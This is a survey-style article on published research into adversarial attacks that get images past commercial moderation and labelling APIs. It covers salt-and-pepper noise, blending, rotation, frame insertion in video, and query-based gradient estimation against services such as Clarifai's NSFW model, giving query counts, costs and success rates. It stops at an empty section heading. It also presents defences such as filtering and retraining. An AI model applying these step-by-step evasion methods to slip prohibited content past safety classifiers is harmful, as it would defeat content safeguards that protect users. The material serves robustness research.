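# Adversarial attacks on commercial image moderation APIs before generative AI

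## What the moderation services returned and how an attack on them is measured

An image moderation API (application programming interface) is an online service that checks pictures for a website or app. The customer's software sends an image, and the service returns labels or scores for content such as nudity or violence. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and the AI company Clarifai all sold such services in the late 2010s. From about 2016 to 2021, researchers tried to get prohibited images past them and often succeeded. Some added random specks or a colour filter to a photograph, while others computed a change to the pixels that would make the service err. People could still tell what the altered pictures showed.

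This work predates the image generators now in wide use. Many of those generators include a similar classifier, called an output checker, that inspects each generated image before the user sees it. How far the older findings apply to output checkers depends on what the researchers attacked and what they counted as a success.

### What a customer bought

Google opened its Cloud Vision API to general use in April 2016. Robinson (2016) reports in *Filtering inappropriate content with the Cloud Vision API* that by August the API had received more than 100 million requests for SafeSearch, which detects unsuitable content. SafeSearch then covered four categories: adult, violence, medical and "spoof", which mostly meant memes. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* now lists a fifth, racy. For each category, a neural network computes a score between 0 and 1. The customer sees only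 one of five phrases based on that score: very unlikely, unlikely, possible, likely or very likely. The customer then decides how to act on it. Robinson suggested that a site that wants to avoid removing innocent pictures should act only on "very likely", and that a more cautious one should review everything from "possible" upwards.

Google defined these categories more narrowly than their names suggest. Its engineers trained the adult classifier to allow nudity in medical, scientific, educational or artistic settings, and a plain picture of a gun does not count as violence. If a test image of either kind passes, that does not count as a successful attack.

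Amazon added moderation to Rekognition, its image recognition service, on 19 April 2017. *Detect explicit or suggestive adult content using Amazon Rekognition* (2017), from its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes the output as a hierarchical list of labels with confidence scores. In a sample answer from the launch post, in AWS's *Amazon Rekognition*, one photograph gets the label "Suggestive" and beneath it "Female Swimwear Or Underwear", both at 83.55 out of 100. Labels this specific could let a dating app allow swimwear but block nudity. By 2020 the list had grown to 10 top-level categories and 35 subcategories, including drugs, gambling and hate symbols, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition adds support for six new content moderation categories*. Rekognition leaves out every label below a minimum confidence, so an empty answer means only that no label reached it. Customers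 can set this minimum themselves, and the default is 50, according to AWS's *ModerationLabel*.

Microsoft's Azure cloud had two overlapping services. Content Moderator gave each image an adult score and a racy score between 0 and 1, each with a true/false flag set by an internal threshold. According to Microsoft's *Learn image moderation concepts*, customers could rely on the flags or choose their own thresholds. Azure's general image analysis service has a third score and flag, for gore, according to Microsoft's documentation. MSDN Magazine (2017), a monthly for Microsoft developers, outlined a workflow that accepted images scoring below 0.7, flagged those above 0.9 and sent the rest to human reviewers.

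The true/false values and the scores did not always agree. In *Azure computer vision and text moderation scoring criteria*, a post on Microsoft's forum, the customer 2JK (2021) reported that a picture of a flag got a racy score above 0.8 and an adult score above 0.7, yet both true/false values were false. A forum moderator passed on the product team's answer that Bing had developed the classifier and that the team had no details of how the true/false value related to the score. Anyone who attacks such a service has to choose which of the two outputs to count, and the choice can change the result.

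The Chinese services returned something closer to a decision. Baidu returned a conclusion (normal, sexy or pornographic), a note on whether it was confirmed, and a probability for each class. Alibaba Cloud customers choose the "scenes" they want checked, such as porn or terrorism, pay for each separately, and get a suggestion to pass or block the image. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) received a single confidence score from 0 to 100 when they queried Alibaba for *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*. Clarifai offered a model with two classes, NSFW ("not safe for work") and SFW, built on about 8 million images, and sold a separate model for drugs and gore.

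The fees below are the ones that Li and colleagues listed, which did not include Clarifai's.

| Service | Score the customer sees | Ready-made verdict | US dollars per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google SafeSearch | Five likelihood phrases, no number | None | 1.50 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0–100 for each label | None; weak labels drop out | 1.00 |
| Microsoft Azure | 0–1 for each category | True/false flags | 1.00 |
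| Clarifai | Likelihood of NSFW and SFW | None | – |
| Baidu | Probability for each class | Normal, sexy or pornographic | 0.17 |
| Alibaba | 0–100 | Pass or block | 0.27 |

Yahoo instead gave its model away. The Register's *Yahoo! couldn't! detect! hackers! in! its! network! but! can! spot! NSFW! smut!* reported the release on 30 September 2016. The model is a slimmed-down 50-layer residual network (a common design for image recognition). Yahoo's engineers first trained it on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, and then on pictures that editors had sorted into suitable and unsuitable. It gives each image a single score between 0 and 1. According to the notes to Yahoo's *open_nsfw*, a score below 0.2 means that the image is probably safe and one above 0.8 that it is probably pornographic. The model does not cover cartoons, sketches or violence. Yahoo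 did not guarantee its accuracy and told developers to choose a threshold by testing the model on their own images. The company did not release the training pictures, but anyone could download the trained network and run it without querying Yahoo.

Vendors could change a commercial model without changing its web address, so an attack's success rate applies only to the month in which it was measured. In August 2019, AWS (2019) added violence to Rekognition's categories and announced that the new version had, on average, a 68% lower false positive rate and a 36% lower false negative rate on nudity and suggestive content. AWS (2024) introduced another model, with 26 new labels and a third level in the hierarchy. Microsoft deprecated Content Moderator in February 2024 and has announced that it will shut the service down on 15 March 2027. The replacement grades content by severity, according to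 Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2020) complained in *Requirements of API Documentation* that vendors of computer vision services did not adequately tell developers how the services changed over time.

### What an attacker can see

Each service is built around a classifier, a function F that takes an image X, represented as a list of numbers, and returns a score for each class. In the standard version, the scores are probabilities that add up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest score. Many commercial services instead return separate scores that need not add up to 1. Li and colleagues point out that probabilities reveal more, because a fall in one class means a rise in another. An attack has to get past the whole commercial "detector", which they stress is usually more than a classifier: it may first locate the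 areas of a picture worth labelling, and a person may review complicated cases.

An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model makes a mistake but a person still recognises the content. In symbols, X* = X + δ, where X is the original image, δ is the change to its pixels, and the model F gives X* a wrong label.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters, knows how and on what data it was trained, and can run it at will. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Yahoo withheld its training pictures, but its model is still a white box in the most important respect, because anyone with the parameters can calculate how much each pixel raises or lowers the score. Soon after the release, *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw* used the parameters to generate pictures that maximized the activation of chosen neurons in the network.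 Nobody outside Google could do this to SafeSearch, because its parameters were not public.

Black-box attackers differ in how much information they get from the target. An attacker who sends no queries must either pick an edit that seems likely to work, such as noise or blur, or compute a perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the real target. An attacker who gets scores can tell which small changes help, even while the image is still blocked. If a change lowers an image's pornography score from 0.93 to 0.91, the attacker keeps it and tries another. If the service returns only "block" or "pass", the same change still returns "block" and the attacker learns almost nothing. Attacks that rely only on these decisions usually start from an image that already passes and make it gradually more like the original, keeping it just close enough to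 the passing side of the boundary to avoid a block. Google's five phrases give more information than a decision but less than a score.

A person who uploads a picture to a forum normally sees only whether it stays up. If they know which vendor the forum uses, they may also be able to get the vendor's scores by opening an account. Li and colleagues assume the attacker is an ordinary client of the service, and they ran all their experiments within the vendors' free quotas. Earlier attacks on cloud classifiers had needed hundreds of thousands of queries to produce one adversarial example. At the listed fees, 100,000 queries cost 150 dollars at Google and 17 at Baidu, which is affordable for a laboratory but expensive for a spammer with a thousand pictures to post.

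### How far the altered image is from the original

Studies of these attacks often use four measures. Let z = X* − X be the list of differences between the altered image X* and the original X, with colour values from 0 to 255.

L₀ is the number of nonzero entries in z. Researchers usually report it as the number of pixels changed, regardless of the size of each change.

L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest single change, max |zᵢ|, however many pixels share it.

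PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the mean squared error (MSE). For an image of m × n pixels with three colour values each,

MSE = (1 / 3mn) · Σ zᵢ²

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The unit is the decibel, and a higher value means the altered image is closer to the original. Li and colleagues give 20 to 40 decibels as the usual range for images that look acceptable.

SSIM (structural similarity) compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark in the two images, one small window at a time, and averages the results. Identical images score 1. A variant, MS-SSIM, repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller copies of both images to measure coarse structure as well as fine detail.

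These measures can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. In a hypothetical picture of 100 × 100 pixels, brightening every colour value by 10 gives an L₀ of 10,000 and an L∞ of 10. Changing only 100 pixels of the original, but shifting their values by 100, gives an L₀ and an L∞ of 100. Both changes have a mean squared error of 100 and therefore the same PSNR, about 28.1 decibels. Most viewers would hardly notice the brightening, but most would see the 100 changed pixels at once as specks. SSIM distinguishes the two changes because specks break up the local pattern, while an even change in brightness leaves it intact.

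### Recognisable is enough

Laboratory studies of adversarial examples usually keep the change too small to see, so that the correct label stays the same and any new answer from the model must be a mistake. But someone evading a moderation filter doesn't need to hide the edit, as long as the picture still serves its purpose. Li and colleagues give the example of a politician's photograph with an insulting slogan on it, which is still insulting after many of its pixels have changed. They conclude that the number of changed pixels cannot by itself measure the quality of such an image. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues found that people who advertise with pornography also left the distortion plainly visible, and the images still attracted customers. They added that nobody had yet found evidence of the near-invisible laboratory attacks in real life.

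Allowing large changes makes evasion easier but harder to measure, because the original label may no longer apply. A pornographic photograph that is blurred enough stops being pornographic, and a service that then passes it is right. PSNR and SSIM can't identify such cases, because they measure closeness to the original, not whether people can still recognise the content. Flipping a photograph left to right, for example, can sharply lower its PSNR while leaving its content easy to recognise. The only direct test is to ask people, so a study that reports a high success rate for a heavy edit should say who looked at the results.

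### Counting successes

The attack success rate is a simple fraction:

attack success rate = images flagged before the edit and passed after it / images flagged before the edit

An attack's success rate should be calculated only over the images that the service flagged before they were altered. Suppose a service flags 80 of 100 unaltered pornographic photographs. After someone adds noise to all 100, it passes 50, which include the 20 it originally missed and 30 new ones. The success rate is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. Dividing all 50 by 100 would give 50%, but that counts the 20 photographs that would have passed without the noise. The error is larger for a worse service that flags only 50 of the unaltered photographs and flags the same 50 after the noise is added. Dividing by 100 again gives 50%, although the attack achieved nothing.

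Success also depends on the customer's threshold. An edit that lowers an image's rating from "very likely" to "possible" on Google's scale gets it past a site that removes only "very likely" images, but not past one that reviews everything rated "possible" or higher. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful when the top label differs from the correct one. By that rule, an attack that changes Baidu's label for a picture from "pornographic" to "sexy" succeeds, although a children's site would presumably still block the picture.

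## Random noise, rotation and blending against cloud image labelling, 2017 to 2019

A simple transformation is an edit, such as noise, rotation or a colour change, that is not tailored to the model it is meant to fool. Between 2017 and 2019, three research groups tested such edits on commercial image services. All three measured ordinary labelling ("cat", "teapot", "building") rather than the detection of nudity or violence, so their results are only indirect evidence about moderation.

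### Impulse noise on Google's labels

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, used the public demonstration page of Google's service on 7 April 2017. For any picture, the page returned labels, detected faces, read printed text and gave SafeSearch ratings. The three researchers, from the University of Washington, mostly used impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise, which makes a random share of an image's values fully dark or fully bright. At a noise density p, each colour value x becomes

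0, with probability p/2

255, with probability p/2

x (no change), with probability 1 − p

The researchers first recorded the service's output for the original picture. They then added noise at a density of 5% and sent the picture again, raising the density by five percentage points each time until the service returned completely different labels. For a portrait, they stopped when the service no longer detected the face, and for a picture of text, when it could no longer read any.

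The labels on 100 ImageNet photographs changed at a mean noise density of 14.25%, and no photograph needed more than 35%. A teapot was labelled "biology" at 10%, and an airplane was labelled "bird" at 20%. Faces needed more noise, with a mean of 23.8% for the first 20 women and the first 20 men in the Faces94 collection. The one text image in the paper needed 35%. Hosseini and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise, which shifts every value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve, and report similar results without figures.

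The attack needed only about three noisy queries for the average photograph, if it used one noisy copy per five-point step, because the mean of 14.25% is 2.85 steps. This mean also overstates the noise needed, because a photograph that survived 10% and failed at 15% counts as 15%, although 11% might have been enough.

A procedure that keeps adding noise until the labels change will eventually succeed, because enough noise destroys any picture. The important results are how much noise it needed and whether people could still tell what the picture showed.

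### How visible the noise was

The damage is easy to calculate for a plain mid-grey image, where every value is 127.5 away from both 0 and 255. The mean squared error is then p × 127.5², and the PSNR simplifies to 10 · log₁₀(4/p), which is about 14.5 decibels at a density of 14.25%.

The share of pixels affected is larger than the noise density. If the noise changes the red, green and blue values independently, a pixel stays intact only when all three values are unchanged. The chance of that is 0.8575³, or about 63%, so roughly 37% of the pixels change. The table gives the same two calculations for the other densities.

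| Noise density | Where it comes from | PSNR on mid-grey | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | First step of the procedure | 19.0 dB | 14% |
| 14.25% | Mean for ImageNet photographs | 14.5 dB | 37% |
| 23.8% | Mean for faces | 12.3 dB | 56% |
| 35% | Highest density any ImageNet photograph needed | 10.6 dB | 73% |

Mid-grey gives the highest PSNR because darker and brighter values have a larger average squared distance from black and white. On an all-black or all-white image, the PSNR at 14.25% noise drops to about 11.5 decibels. Even at the first step, the PSNR is just below the usual range of 20 to 40 decibels, which Hosseini and colleagues also cite.

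The university's electrical engineering department spoke of "a small amount of noise" when it announced the result on 25 April 2017, although anyone would notice it at once. The sample pictures remain recognisable, but Hosseini and colleagues report no test with viewers, and at 35% noise some pictures with fine detail may well have become hard to read.

### No prohibited images

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that adding noise to inappropriate pictures could get them past an image filter, but they did not test this. They used no pornographic or violent images and report no SafeSearch ratings, although the demonstration page supplied these ratings.

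Noise that defeats labelling could plausibly defeat moderation too, but that needed a separate test. A labelling service chooses among thousands of categories, so there are many wrong labels it could give a noisy picture of a teapot. SafeSearch computes a separate score for adult content, and noise that disguises a teapot might leave that score above a customer's threshold or even raise it. Face detection is probably a closer comparison, since it also looks for one kind of content, and it took about two-thirds more noise to defeat than labelling did. Direct evidence for moderation came later, including in *Old Tricks, New Models*, where Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) got some pornographic photographs past three services with this kind of noise.

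### Filtering the noise out first

Hosseini and colleagues proposed cleaning each picture before classifying it, so Google would not have to retrain anything. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so a filter can replace a corrupted value with a weighted average of the values around it. This works well on impulse noise, which leaves many of the original values unchanged. For Gaussian noise, which alters every value a little, they used a filter that smooths the whole image.

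In one example, the service labelled a photograph of an antelope "mammal" (92%) and "gazelle" (91%). With 10% impulse noise added, it returned "ecosystem", "leaf", "forest" and "flower". After filtering, it returned "mammal" and "gazelle" again with the same confidence, and the restored picture had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 33 decibels. Restored portraits and the restored text image had PSNRs between 33 and 40 decibels, and the service could again detect the faces and read the text.

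Hosseini and colleagues filtered all their noisy ImageNet and face pictures and reported that the service then returned "mostly the same outputs" as for the originals. They gave no recovery rate and no results for filtering clean pictures, which would make up nearly all of a real service's traffic and could lose detail when filtered. Li and colleagues later tested noise filters on a larger scale, with services that detect prohibited content.

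It is not known whether Google took the advice, but later studies of face detection suggest it may have. In May 2021, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson applied 15 kinds of damage, including impulse noise, to photographs at five strengths each, and sent about five million of the altered images to the face detectors of Amazon, Microsoft and Google (*Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, 2021). Google's detector handled noise better than the other two, and they guessed that Google might be removing noise before detection. Dooley, Wei and colleagues added three academic models in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022). On one of their four face collections, noise was the hardest kind of damage for every model except Google's, which did worst on artificial snow. Either a noise filter or training on noisy pictures would explain both results, and nobody outside Google could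 tell which it was.

Other vendors' services still had trouble with heavy noise several years later. In *OODFace* (2024), three commercial face recognition services rejected 86% to 100% of portraits with salt-and-pepper noise. Rejection is a safe failure for an identity check because nobody gets in, but when a moderation service finds nothing in a noisy picture, many customers will treat the empty result as permission to publish it.

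### One frame per second on Google's video service

A few weeks before the noise experiments, the same group had fooled an even easier target, Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API, which labels the contents of videos. In *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) took three of Google's sample videos and inserted a picture of a car, a building, a plate of food or a laptop every two seconds, which is one frame in 50 at 25 frames per second. In all 12 combinations of video and picture, the API's labels described only the inserted picture. It labelled a wildlife film containing the car picture "Audi", with 98% confidence.

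In a longer study that August, *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) worked out why. They made a one-minute video that showed the same building in every frame. Every label was about cars when they replaced the first frame of each second with a car, but about buildings when they replaced any other frame instead. The service was evidently labelling videos from the first frame of each second and ignoring the other 24. The pattern was easy to find because the service gave identical answers whenever they sent the same video twice.

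An inserted frame lasts 40 milliseconds, slightly less than the 50 or so that a viewer needs to take in a picture. The group also found less obtrusive versions of the attack. Blending 75% of the original frame with 25% of a car image produced only car labels. Adding 5% impulse noise to the first frame of each second produced entirely irrelevant labels, although many still photographs had kept at least some of their labels at that density. The service withstood videos made from conventional adversarial examples, whose perturbations are computed to fool a model. The researchers had expected video compression to remove much of such a fine pattern.

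The inserted pictures exploited the way Google's service sampled frames. Its image recognition worked properly, since the frames it examined did show a car. Hosseini and colleagues therefore suggested choosing the frames at random. With one inserted frame among 25, a randomly chosen frame would be the inserted one only 4% of the time. They could not change Google's sampling, so they imitated random sampling by placing the car at random. Even with two car frames per second, the service returned mostly the original labels and none about cars.

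They warned that someone could hide illegal footage behind harmless frames in the same way, but again they tested no such footage. Google's service was in beta, and the company did not use it on YouTube or in its other products, according to the trade publication Marketing Dive.

### Four edits on four services

Hosseini and colleagues had studied one company's service, using mainly one kind of edit. Goodman and Wei (2019) compared services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*. Both worked at Baidu, which sold a competing service that they did not include.

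They used 100 cat pictures from ImageNet, cut to 224 × 224 pixels, and applied four simple transformations at four settings each:

- Gaussian noise, with a strength parameter from 0.05 to 0.20
- salt-and-pepper noise, at densities from 1% to 4%
- rotation by 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees, with black filling at the edges
- removal of colour, by keeping only the red, green or blue values or by converting the picture to grey

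An attack succeeded if the service's top label was anything other than "cat". Both kinds of noise succeeded almost every time at Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. Amazon still labelled more than half of the cats correctly on average, and Goodman and Wei speculated that it cleaned up pictures before classifying them. The summary rates below appear to be for the most damaging edit at each service.

| Service | Unaltered cats mislabelled | Success of simple transformations | Success of blending |
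|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1 of 100 | 54% | 98% |
| Google | 3 of 100 | 98% | 98% |
| Microsoft | 42 of 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Clarifai | 3 of 100 | 98% | 98% |

Microsoft's service mislabelled 42 of the 100 unaltered cat pictures, and these errors appear to count as attack successes. Goodman and Wei counted wrong top labels among all 100 cats and mention no exclusions, so the original pictures would score a 42% success rate without any alteration. The scoring may partly explain the errors, because the same service labelled 98 of 100 other animals correctly. Taken literally, the rule would count an answer such as "mammal" as a mistake.

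The flaw makes no difference when the measured rate is 100%. If Microsoft recognised none of the 100 altered cats, it also missed all 58 that it had originally recognised, so the corrected rate is still 100%. For Amazon the corrected rate lies between 53.5% and 54.5%. The flaw matters for milder edits, where a measured rate of 60% at Microsoft could mean that only 18 of the 58 recognised cats (31%) changed their label.

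The results for Google are also hard to compare with those of 2017. Goodman and Wei fooled Google's service with less impulse noise than the 5% at which Hosseini and colleagues began. On mid-grey, a density of 4% gives a PSNR of 20 decibels, so Goodman and Wei's pictures were noticeably less degraded. But they needed to displace only the top label, whereas Hosseini and colleagues added noise until every label was wrong. The small size of the cat pictures may also have made the attack easier. The results therefore don't show that Google's service became more fragile in the two years between the studies.

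### Blending with a second picture

Goodman and Wei's own contribution was to mix the cat with a background picture. If X is the cat, B the background and α the cat's share, the blended picture is

X* = αX + (1 − α)B

With α between 0.1 and 0.2, this fooled all four services nearly every time, including Amazon. The rate fell as the cat's share rose.

These edits are severe. At α = 0.2, a difference of 100 brightness levels between a cat's fur and the wall behind it shrinks to 20, while the background image keeps four-fifths of its contrast. Goodman and Wei say that people can still make out the cat, and they give an example, but they did not test this with a group of viewers. Even if people can, a service that names the background is arguably right, since the picture is 80% background, but its answer is scored as an error because only "cat" counts as correct.

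Moderation would differ from labelling because a service should report nudity anywhere in a picture, however prominent the rest is. An explicit photograph blended in at one-fifth strength might get through, but it would be so faint that there would be much less reason to post it. The blended video frames of 2017 kept a 75% share of the original and looked far closer to normal, but they worked only because the service ignored all the clean frames in between.

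Goodman and Wei passed a blended picture of a cat through the first layer of VGG19, a standard image classifier, to see what blending does inside a network. That layer's features already contained a lot of the background and had lost much of the cat. Noise also damages a network's features, and Yuan and colleagues studied this effect in pornographic advertisements.

### Retraining as a defence

Goodman and Wei could not retrain a commercial model, so they tested their defence on a small model of their own. They trained VGG19 to distinguish cats from tench, goldfish and white sharks, using 1,300 training pictures and 50 validation pictures of each. For the defended version, they randomly rotated, flipped, cropped and greyscaled the training pictures, and filtered noise before classification. A median filter, which replaces each pixel's value with the middle value in its neighbourhood, worked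 best on salt-and-pepper noise, while a smoothing filter worked better on Gaussian noise.

The varied training cost little on clean pictures, where accuracy slipped from 99.5% to 98.5%. On altered pictures, the full defence helped as follows.

| Edit | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 60% | 80% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 50% | 95% |
| Rotation | 70% | 80% |
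| Removal of colour | 40% | 80% |
| Blending | 25% | 40% |

Guessing among four equally common classes is right 25% of the time, so blending had reduced the undefended network to chance. The defence recovered little of the lost accuracy. Its large gain on salt-and-pepper noise supports the earlier proposal to filter pictures first, and it used an ordinary median filter that any service could run. Filtering did not help with rotation, where all the improvement came from training on rotated pictures, so a vendor has to anticipate each kind of edit.

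How well this would work in a commercial service is much less certain. Telling a cat from three kinds of fish is far easier than choosing among thousands of labels or deciding whether a photograph is pornographic or just shows a swimsuit. Goodman and Wei also chose their filter sizes by testing them on validation pictures and describe no separate test set, so the accuracies may be somewhat too high.

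### Turning the picture

Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images*, tested rotation in finer steps. They rotated 100 street photographs through a full circle, three degrees at a time, filled the corners with black and sent every version to Google's service, making about 12,000 queries. Small rotations reduced the number of high-confidence labels, and large rotations removed most of them.

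Their strict error measure gives each original label a weight in proportion to its confidence, with the weights adding up to 100. The error is the total weight lost after rotation, counting all of a label's weight if it disappears and part of it if it returns with lower confidence. In their worked example, five of eight labels remained and the error was 36%. New labels do not reduce the error, even when they fit. When one photograph's label changed from "Landmark" to "Architecture", the change counted as a failure, although both words could describe the same building. The measure is therefore a much better guide to how much Google's answers changed than to how often they were wrong. Because of the black corners, it also cannot separate the effect of turning the picture from the effect of the added border.

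As a remedy, Apte and colleagues used 41,372 street photographs to train a separate ResNet50 network to estimate how far a picture had been rotated. The network had 360 possible answers, one for each degree. It sometimes left a picture exactly upside down, so they ran each corrected picture through it a second time. They trimmed the black border and sent the result to Google. The labels were mostly the same as for the original, and the errors were much lower than for the rotated pictures.

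Apte and colleagues also say that rotated versions of inappropriate pictures can bypass image filters, but they cite a web article for this and did not test any such pictures. If this is true, rotation would be useful for evading filters, because it removes almost nothing from the picture and a viewer can undo it by turning a phone. Their remedy might be harder to apply to these pictures, because a close-up of a body often lacks the vertical walls and sky that show which way is up in a street photograph.

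## Perturbations computed by querying the service

An attacker who uses the model's answers to decide how to change each pixel can succeed with much smaller changes than random noise requires. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018) compared the two approaches in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, using a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. When each colour value could change by at most 8 levels out of 255, random changes fooled the network on 19% of the photographs. Changes computed from the network's scores fooled it on 86% after one step and on all of them after ten, but the ten steps took 61,440 queries for a picture of only 32 × 32 pixels.

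### Estimating a gradient one value at a time

A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient of the score F, which is a list of slopes. Each slope gives the rate at which the score rises as one colour value rises. To lower a pornography score, the attacker moves every value slightly in its downhill direction:

X* = X − ε · sign(gradient of F at X)

The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each slope, so each pixel value changes by ε or not at all. Several small steps usually work better than one large one, because the slopes change as the picture changes.

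A black-box attacker can't calculate the slopes but can measure them by a method called finite differences. The attacker raises one colour value xᵢ by a small amount h, sends the picture, then lowers the value by h and sends it again:

slope for xᵢ ≈ [F(xᵢ + h) − F(xᵢ − h)] / 2h

Suppose raising one pixel's red value by two levels gives a score of 0.9298, and lowering it by two levels gives 0.9302. The slope is −0.0001 per level, so adding a little red to that pixel helps the attacker.

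Computing one gradient takes two queries per colour value, so a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, needs 301,056 queries. At Google's 2019 price of 1.50 dollars per 1,000 queries, one gradient would cost about 450 dollars and ten steps about 4,500. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that Google allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute, so each gradient would take almost three hours.

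Bhagoji and colleagues reduced the number of queries by changing many randomly chosen values at once. With k values in each group, a picture with d values needs about 2d/k queries per gradient. Every value in a group gets the same estimated slope, the group's average. This discards most of the detail, but the attack works almost as well. Groups of eight cut the ten-step attack from 61,440 queries to 7,680, and it still fooled the network on 99% of the photographs.

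The attack also used the logarithms of the scores, which helps when a model is nearly certain. A fall in the NSFW score from 0.999 to 0.998 is small, but the SFW score doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, which is a large and easily measured change on a logarithmic scale.

### Clarifai's moderation models

Bhagoji and colleagues then attacked two of Clarifai's commercial models for detecting prohibited content, the NSFW model and the Content Moderation model. Their evidence is therefore more direct than that from the experiments with cats and teapots.

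For Clarifai's NSFW model, Bhagoji and colleagues gathered public images indexed under words such as "erotic" and chose 30 that resembled Clarifai's own sample pictures. They shrank the large ones to a size suitable for a discussion forum. They considered all 30 clearly NSFW but report that Clarifai flagged only 21. They rightly left the other nine out of the success rate.

The researchers allowed changes of up to 16 levels, grouped 10,000 colour values at a time and took five steps. A picture of 256 × 256 pixels then has 20 groups and needs 40 queries per gradient, or 200 in all. With these settings, 16 of the 21 pictures (76%) passed. They then used smaller groups and more steps on the five that had failed, and four of those passed, bringing the total to 20 of 21, the reported 95.2%. The successful attacks took 228 queries on average and about a minute each.

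The 76% rate is the better estimate of how often one fixed method works, although with so few pictures the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 92%. The 95% rate is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve by retrying with other settings.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports that Clarifai charged at least 2.40 dollars per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price 228 queries cost only 55 cents, and the first 2,500 would have covered about ten pictures. The changes to the pictures were milder than the noise in the earlier studies. If no pixel value changes by more than 16 levels, the PSNR can't fall below about 24 decibels, whereas impulse noise at just 5% density gives 19 decibels on mid-grey.

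The evidence on the Content Moderation model consists of examples, with no success rate. The model labelled a photograph of a white drug and a syringe "drug" with a confidence of 1.0. After 197 queries, it labelled the altered version "safe" with a confidence of 0.67, although a person could still clearly see the drug. Two pictures of gore took 110 and 220 queries. Five other examples in the supplement took between 810 and 1,600, so the number of queries varied widely around the average of 228. In one case the label changed from "drugs" to "explicit", which most sites would also block.

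Rounding the scores to two decimal places would have made the attack harder. In laboratory tests, rounding cut the highest success rate to 28%, although Bhagoji and colleagues warned that it would also inconvenience honest customers.

### Measuring slopes in random directions

Ilyas and colleagues went further and gave up measuring separate pixels or groups. They added faint random noise to the whole picture, looked at how the score changed, and repeated this with fresh noise. Their method is a form of natural evolution strategies (NES), a general technique for optimising a function without knowing its slopes. Its estimate of the gradient is

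g = (1 / nσ) · Σ F(X + σδᵢ) · δᵢ

Here n is the number of noisy copies, δᵢ is the noise in copy i, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The noise is drawn from a bell curve separately for every colour value. Each noise pattern is weighted by the score it produced, so the sum gives a direction that tends to raise the score. An attacker who wants to lower the score changes the image in the opposite direction.

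The formula comes from replacing the picture's score with the average score of its noisy copies. The slope of that average depends on how the probability of drawing each copy changes when the picture changes. The attacker knows these probabilities, having chosen the noise, and can therefore calculate the slope from the model's scores without knowing the model's own slopes.

Ilyas and colleagues used each noise pattern twice, once added to the image and once subtracted from it. The part of the score that both copies share cancels, leaving a finite difference along a random direction.

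Inception-v3 is a standard ImageNet classifier that takes 299 × 299 pixel images. Estimating one gradient on it by finite differences would take 536,406 queries, but natural evolution strategies (NES) used 50. Fifty answers can't determine 268,203 slopes, one for each color value in the image, so each estimate is very rough. The estimates are right on average, though, and many of their errors cancel over a few hundred steps.

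The test was harder than evading moderation, where any harmless label would do. For each picture, the researchers drew a wrong label at random and counted a success only if the classifier returned that label. They could change each colour value by at most 5% of the full range, about 13 levels. The last column gives the cost of the median number of queries at Google's price.

| What the attacker sees | Pictures | Success | Median queries | Cost in US dollars |
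|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | 17 |
| Top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | 74 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million | 4,050 |

Because the service returned only a label, the researchers had to estimate a score themselves. They sent 50 slightly noisy versions of each picture and counted how many received the label they wanted. Noise is less likely to change the label of a picture well inside the label's boundary than one near it, so the count can replace the score in the NES formula, but each gradient then takes about 50 times as many queries.

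### Google's incomplete answers

Google's labelling service returns only its top labels, and the number of labels varies by image. An attacker who wants a photograph of skiers labelled "dog" has no score to raise at first, because "dog" isn't on the list.

Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting from a photograph that the service already labelled "dog". They brought it closer to the photograph of the skiers, stopping before "dog" dropped off the list of labels, then used NES to raise the score for "dog" so that they could move closer again. They repeated these steps until the picture looked like the skiers, with no colour value differing from the skiers photograph by more than 10% of the full range. Google labelled the result "Dog" with a score of 91%.

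They describe this as the first targeted attack on Google's service, but show it for only one picture. The other labels were "Snow" (84%), "Arctic", "Winter" and "Ice", so the service still described most of the scene correctly. This matters for moderation because a customer looks for a particular label anywhere in the list. An attacker would have to remove "nudity" altogether, not just put another label above it.

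Moderation is easier to attack than labelling in another respect, because a service that flags a picture usually returns the score for the flagged category, which is the number the attacker wants to lower. Amazon's service stops returning the label once its confidence falls below the customer's minimum, but by then the attack has succeeded. SafeSearch is harder to attack this way because it returns one of five phrases instead of a score, and small changes to the picture usually leave the phrase the same.

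### The Boundary Attack

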